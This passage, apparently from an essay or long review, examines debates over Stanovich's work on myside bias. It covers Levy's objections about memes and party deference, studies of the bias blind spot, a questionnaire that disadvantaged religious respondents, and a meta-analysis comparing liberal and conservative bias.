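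Levy thinks the theory of memes is unnecessary, because the distinction between testable and distal beliefs already explains everything the theory does. He also finds it unpersuasive, because he can't imagine how a group of memes could develop the ability to recognise and fight off hostile ideas except through myside bias, which the theory is supposed to explain.

Levy is too pessimistic about the mechanism. Suppose a rumour about a medicine circulates in two versions, one of which adds that doctors take money to deny it. People who hear that version will be less likely to drop it when a doctor contradicts them, so after a while more people will believe it than the other. This can happen without the rumour recognising anything, but only if people use what they believe about doctors to judge what doctors tell them, and that is knowledge projection. So memes could help to explain why some beliefs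 produce more bias than others, but not why people are capable of the bias.

Even that smaller explanation needs a measure, separate from the bias, of how well a belief resists contradiction. Otherwise, saying that people are biased about a belief because it repels contrary ideas only restates the finding. Researchers could have judges rate how hard various beliefs are to refute, then test whether the ratings predict bias better than the strength of people's opinions does. Levy suspects that the idea's real value to Stanovich is practical, since people may find it easier to question a belief if they think of it as something they caught.

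The most important disagreement is about deference. Stanovich thinks people should not adopt their party's position on every issue, because parties bundle unrelated policies together to win votes. Agreeing with the Democrats about climate change is no reason to follow them on the minimum wage. Levy replies that other people's opinions are evidence. If he adds up a column of figures and gets 945, and 28 schoolchildren independently get 944, he should doubt his answer even if he is much better at arithmetic. Political leaders who share his values are likely to weigh expert testimony as he would if he understood it, and other party members would probably object if those leaders said something foolish. He knows his party must be wrong about some things, but he doesn't know which, so on any particular issue he expects to do better by following the party than by being neutral.

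Levy is right that beliefs learned from other people can be rational, and this is a serious problem for Stanovich's suggestion that people should distrust convictions they didn't think their way to. Levy's case for deferring to a party is weaker. The schoolchildren's agreement is persuasive because they worked independently, and Levy himself lists independence among the complications. Party members copy one another, and a thousand people repeating one source add little to it. If the leaders choose their evidence to suit the party's values, their followers also inherit their myside bias.

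Deference to a party also justifies only as much confidence as the party's record supports. If a voter thinks her party gets disputed facts right six times in ten, she should start at 60%, which isn't far from Stanovich's 50%. To start at 95%, she would need a much higher opinion of the party's record, and evidence for that opinion from outside the party.

Levy could accept all this and still say that a voter who sincerely overrates her party is responding rationally to misleading evidence. He separates rationality from accuracy, so someone can be rational and still be badly wrong for life. For example, he thinks Stanovich relied on poor sources in the last chapter but may have been rational to do so. Stanovich is more interested in why people fail to converge on the facts, and for that purpose it matters less whether each of them is to blame.

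In his first reply, *A Rational Disagreement about Myside Bias* (2021), Stanovich praised two early reviews of the book as "in-depth and theoretically astute" but accused Levy of misreading it at several points. Levy answered in *The Bias that Unites Us* that Stanovich had misread his review, and that perhaps neither of them had been clear enough. In his second reply, Stanovich wrote that they agreed on many things and differed in emphasis and framing, and that he was more inclined than Levy to stress the agreement.

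Stanovich and Levy agree on a good deal, including that most people get their convictions from their communities. But Stanovich treats this as a reason for doubt, while Levy treats the community's opinion as evidence. They therefore disagree about whether a partisan who learns where her views came from should become less confident.

Levy (2022), in *Bad Beliefs*, extends his position to beliefs such as climate change denial, arguing that people form them by responding rationally to the evidence around them. *Believing badly ain't so bad*, a review of the book, contrasts this with the usual explanation that such beliefs come from cognitive biases, such as a tendency to assume that big events must have big causes. In a later reply to critics, Levy concedes that his account has gaps but maintains that people form bad beliefs in a largely rational way. The philosophers Robert Simpson and Toby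 Handfield have since objected that he confuses an individual's rational response to evidence with a group's success in finding the truth, and that his view requires uncritical deference to anyone who looks like an expert. Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, rejects this as a bad mischaracterisation of his view.

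## Do educated people and political psychologists overlook their own bias?

Stanovich thinks both groups overlook their own bias, and that educated people's overconfidence has damaged the psychology of politics. In Quillette, he argues that intelligent people are usually right to think they are less biased than others, but that they also assume this about myside bias, without good reason. He adds that professors with strong political views are especially likely to believe they reasoned their way to them.

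Stanovich adds that most university teachers are liberal, particularly in psychology, sociology and political science, which study why people vote as they do. If a liberal professor's assumptions distort her study of conservatives, her colleagues are unlikely to notice, because most of them share those assumptions.

### The bias blind spot

In 2002 the psychologist Emily Pronin and colleagues had people read short descriptions of biases and rate how prone they and others were to each. Depending on the study, the others were the average American, classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. People rated themselves as less biased than the others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. They rated people they knew well more favourably, and mostly rated a parent about the same as themselves.

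West, Meserve and Stanovich extended this work in 2012 to biases such as judging a decision by its outcome. Students who reported higher scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, had larger blind spots. Stanovich thinks their confidence is mostly justified, but in the 2012 study the size of people's blind spots was generally unrelated to how well they avoided the biases.

*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) retested the link between ability and the bias blind spot, using a short reasoning test instead of self-reported scores. In the first experiment, 653 Canadians and Americans rated susceptibility to seven biases on a scale from 1 to 7. Their mean ratings were 4.73 for the average respondent and 4.20 for themselves. More able people tended to have larger blind spots (a correlation of .20), as did people who scored higher on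 actively open-minded thinking (.16). A second experiment with 404 people gave nearly the same correlations.

A correlation of .20 is small. For someone more able than five people in six, it implies an expected gap of about 0.7 points between the two ratings, compared with 0.5 for an average person. The source of the correlation is also unclear. In the first experiment, more able participants rated their own bias lower than others rated theirs. In the second, they rated their own bias no lower but rated other people's bias higher.

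The second experiment also measured six biases. More able people showed less belief bias, less anchoring and less of a tendency to judge decisions by their outcomes. But these differences did not explain their larger blind spots, so Mandel and colleagues rejected the explanation Stanovich favours, that able people's confidence comes from being less biased. Their test was not very sensitive, because they measured each bias with a single task, but Stanovich still lacks good evidence for his explanation.

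Mandel and colleagues prefer to explain the blind spot by how psychologists ask the questions. Researchers usually tell participants that people in general show a bias, then ask about the average respondent, so many participants may just repeat what they have read. In the first experiment, 74% rated the average respondent above the middle of the scale, while 50% rated themselves above it. The way the questions are asked explains why people give others high ratings, but it only partly excuses the lower ratings they give themselves, because someone who learns that people in general show a bias has some reason to suspect that she does too.

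A larger problem for Stanovich's argument is that these correlations average over many biases, while he expects able people to be most mistaken about myside bias. One item in the first experiment came close to myside bias. It described people who hear something bad about a favourite politician, argue against it in their heads and end up liking the politician more. Participants thought they were less prone to this than others, too (4.16 compared with 4.80). A direct test would check whether more able people are especially overconfident about that item. It would also include professors, since Mandel and colleagues recruited their participants from online panels.

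### A questionnaire that put religious people at a disadvantage

Stanovich complains that political psychologists often choose questions that build in the result they expect. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, give an example from a standard personality test. People score as less open on it if they think we should look to religious authorities for moral decisions. The test has no corresponding item about secular authorities, so someone who relies on a university bioethicist for moral guidance loses no points.

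The choice of target groups can have the same effect in research on prejudice. If a study measures hostility only towards groups that conservatives tend to dislike, conservatives will look more prejudiced. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) cites research suggesting that liberals and conservatives are both intolerant, but of different people. In their later reply to critics, Ditto and colleagues cite studies in which minor changes of wording determined which side appeared more dogmatic or authoritarian.

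Stanovich's best example is his own mistake. In 1999 he and two colleagues added nine items to their questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, to measure how willing people are to revise their beliefs. A typical belief-revision item is "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence." Years later, other researchers using short versions of the questionnaire found that religious people scored far lower, with correlations between −.58 and −.70, whereas Stanovich's group had consistently found correlations between −.25 and −.40.

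Stanovich and Toplak traced the discrepancy to the belief-revision items, which made up between a quarter and a third of their own versions but between half and 71% of the short ones. They suspected that people were interpreting the word "belief" differently. A religious person is likely to think of her faith, while a secular person may think of something easy to give up, such as a preference for Pepsi over Coke, and readily agree that she would change her mind. They doubted that she would agree as readily if she were thinking of her belief that she was right to vote against Donald Trump.

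In an experiment published in 2019, Stanovich and Toplak confirmed that the word "belief" affected religious people differently. It inflated the questionnaire's correlation with religiosity and, to a lesser extent, with political ideology. When Pennycook and colleagues replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation with religious belief weakened from −.42 to −.20. Stanovich and Toplak now estimate that the true correlation is between −.20 and −.30, and their latest version of the questionnaire, which has 13 items, avoids the word.

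The size of the error matters because short questionnaires are not very reliable, and correcting for that makes the correlation even stronger. If a study finds a correlation of −.65 and both of its measures have a reliability of .7, the correlation between the underlying traits would be −.65 ÷ .7, or about −.93. Psychologists would then be telling the public that being religious is practically the same as being closed-minded. Stanovich told The College Fix, a news site about American universities, that he wanted to publish the correction quickly because the error might have affected research he had helped create.

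Stanovich and Toplak blame their own secular outlook. Everyone who wrote the items was secular, and they think they would have noticed the problem sooner if religious people had come out as the more open-minded. This is good evidence for part of Stanovich's argument, because for almost twenty years people with a shared background missed a fault that a religious colleague might have spotted at once. But secular researchers also discovered the fault, by comparing their results with those of other laboratories, and then published it, which suggests that a uniform group can correct its mistakes, though it may be slow to do so.

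In a second Quillette essay, *The Social Science Monoculture Doubles Down* (2021), Stanovich claims that psychology's errors always go in the same direction, like a shop's mistakes that always overcharge the customer. He would need many more cases to show this. Someone would have to collect errors in political psychology without knowing which side they favoured, and then count how many favoured each side.

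More recent work suggests that psychologists should distinguish open-mindedness from liberalism. Dolan (2026) reports a study in *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* in which open-minded thinking predicted healthy reasoning better than identifying as a liberal did, although the two often go together.

### Are liberals less biased than conservatives?

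A mostly liberal faculty might be less of a problem if liberals were less prone to myside bias. Stanovich responds to this with Ditto and colleagues' meta-analysis of many American experiments. In each, people judged information that was identical except for which political side it favoured. In one classic study, supporters and opponents of the death penalty judged research on whether it deters murder, and both groups rated the methods more highly when the results supported their view. In another, people liked a welfare policy more when the experimenter attributed it to their own party.

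Stanovich's essay refers to 41 studies and over 12,000 people, figures that come from the 2017 preprint of *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* by Ditto, Liu and colleagues. The version published in 2018 covers more experiments. The effect sizes in the table are correlations, where 0 would mean that people treated welcome and unwelcome information alike.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 published version |
|---|---|---|
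| Experiments | 41 | 51 |
| Participants | Over 12,000 | 18,815 |
| Bias overall | .254 | .245 |
| Bias among liberals | .248 | .235 |
| Bias among conservatives | .247 | .255 |

The difference between liberals and conservatives is not statistically significant in the published version, so using the older figures does not affect Stanovich's conclusion. But the results varied widely between experiments. In an experiment about the Zika virus, with 1,391 people, the effect was .208 for conservatives and .026 for liberals. In another about several social policies, with 211 people, it was .536 for liberals and −.201 for conservatives, who on average preferred the liberal material.

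In *False Equivalence*, Baron and Jost (2019) reject the conclusion that liberals and conservatives are equally biased. Jonathan Baron is a psychologist who introduced the idea of actively open-minded thinking, and John Jost studies the psychology of ideology. They argue that researchers had chosen topics and materials for other purposes, in ways that tended to avoid differences between the two sides. Ditto and colleagues reply that liberal researchers might just as easily have chosen topics that hid liberal bias. They also see an advantage in the fact that most of the researchers were not trying to compare the two sides, because those researchers had no favoured result.

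Neither side can show what the researchers' motives were, but the choice of topics matters. If conservatives are more biased about some issues and liberals about others, the average depends on how many experiments deal with each. Ditto and colleagues found no significant differences between topics, but they had only three to six experiments on each of the six topics they could compare, too few to rule out such differences.

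Baron and Jost also object that the experiments may only show people using their prior beliefs reasonably. Ditto and colleagues answer that prior beliefs should affect what a person concludes after reading a study, but not how good she thinks the study is. They therefore left out experiments that measured only people's general opinions afterwards.

This answer is too strict. Ann and Ben reasonably came to trust the same source to different degrees, and someone who rates a study's quality may likewise be judging how much to trust the researchers. Ditto and colleagues' answer works better for experiments in which participants can see exactly what the researchers did, because less depends on trust.

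Equal effects also needn't mean that both sides make equal errors. Suppose one side's prior beliefs are accurate and the other's are not. Both sides could discount unwelcome studies by the same amount, but only the side with inaccurate beliefs would be discounting good evidence. The meta-analysis cannot show whether this happens because it does not measure whose beliefs are accurate.

Baron and Jost think other research shows that intellectual virtues are more common among liberals. Ditto and colleagues respond that such research mostly measures general tendencies, such as a need for order, rather than how people treat particular evidence. Counting false beliefs would not settle the question either. Brewminate's *Susceptibility of Conservatives to Political Misperceptions* points out that conservatives could believe more falsehoods without being more biased, if the most publicised falsehoods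 happen to favour conservatives. Liberals would then be right to reject those falsehoods, but might do so out of loyalty.

Stanovich's argument about universities requires only that liberals show substantial bias, and the meta-analysis supports that well. His statement in Quillette that liberals and conservatives do not differ in rationality, intelligence or knowledge is much broader, and the meta-analysis did not test it.

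### Identity politics, parties and universities

In the book's last chapter, Stanovich argues that identity politics worsens myside bias by encouraging people to treat factual questions as questions about who they are. Evidence can help settle how much of the gender wage gap is due to discrimination, for example, but a person who sees the answer as part of her identity will defend it as a conviction. Ethos notes that the kind of identity politics practised by Martin Luther King and Gandhi can help marginalised people gain equal rights, and says that Stanovich's warning concerns a "bad" kind that sets groups against each other.

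Stanovich advises against adopting a party's whole package of opinions. CEI turns this advice into a rule of thumb that if people's views on one issue predict their views on an unrelated one, both issues are probably prone to myside bias. Its example is abortion and the trial of Kyle Rittenhouse, whom a jury acquitted of homicide after he shot three men during unrest in Wisconsin. The rule can mislead, since a general principle may connect issues that look unrelated.

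The proposals for universities are more drastic. CEI's list includes holding what Stanovich calls "grievance studies" departments to the standards of other disciplines, taking politics out of mission statements and administrative jobs, and changing how universities fund research, hire staff and admit students. Stanovich thinks a university should teach students to see a question from other people's perspectives, which students find difficult, instead of affirming the identities they arrived with.

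He also argues that universities have lost the public's trust and deserve to. If academics would report a conclusion whether or not it were true, their report is no evidence for it. He thinks this now applies to research on immigration, income inequality, sex differences and many other contested subjects. But pressure on researchers can weaken evidence without making it worthless. Suppose a study supporting a popular conclusion has a 90% chance of appearing if the conclusion is true and a 45% chance if it is false. Its appearance still doubles the odds that the conclusion is true.

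The important question is therefore how much the pressure distorts research, and Stanovich's essay relies mainly on well-known disputes. In one, dozens of academics signed an open letter demanding that a journal retract Rebecca Tuvel's article comparing transracialism with transgenderism. Such cases show that scholars can suffer for making unpopular arguments, but not how often this happens or how much it skews the results of a whole field. Stanovich also observes that only Democrats still thoroughly trust university research. That could be because everyone else has noticed the pressure, but myside bias would produce the same pattern if the research tends to support Democrats' views.

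Levy admires most of the book but thinks the last chapter "falls well below the standard of the rest". He finds Stanovich credulous towards crude attacks on "woke" thought, and says the chapter makes the errors that come from gathering and judging evidence in one's own favour. The criticism is fair to the extent that the chapter, like the essay, rests its case against universities on a selection of their worst moments, since Stanovich himself worries about biased selection of evidence.

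CEI's reviewer is more sympathetic and named the book one of the best of 2021, mainly for the idea in chapter 4 that beliefs acquire people. The reviewer also calls the book "poorly organized" and Stanovich "no prose stylist", and doubts that universities will adopt the reforms soon. CEI is a free-market think tank and is likely to welcome criticism of left-wing academics, so its agreement on that point is weak support.

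Ethos recommends the book to policymakers, who are often highly educated themselves. It suggests they check their surveys for loaded questions and be curious about citizens who seem irrational to them. But it overstates one of Stanovich's claims by saying that cognitive elites are more susceptible to myside bias than other people, when he thinks they are about equally susceptible. Ethos also says he could have said more about social practices that might reduce the bias, and suggests that people who belong to several communities will have more than one side to be loyal to.

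A more modest reform, adversarial collaboration, would address the faults in political psychology by having researchers who disagree design a study together and decide beforehand which results would count against each of them. A religious psychologist working with Stanovich's group in 1999 might have objected to the word "belief" before anyone answered the questionnaire. Baron and Jost could agree with Ditto and colleagues on a fair list of topics before anyone ran new experiments. But such projects need researchers who disagree, and if Stanovich is right about the politics of his field, it has few conservatives.
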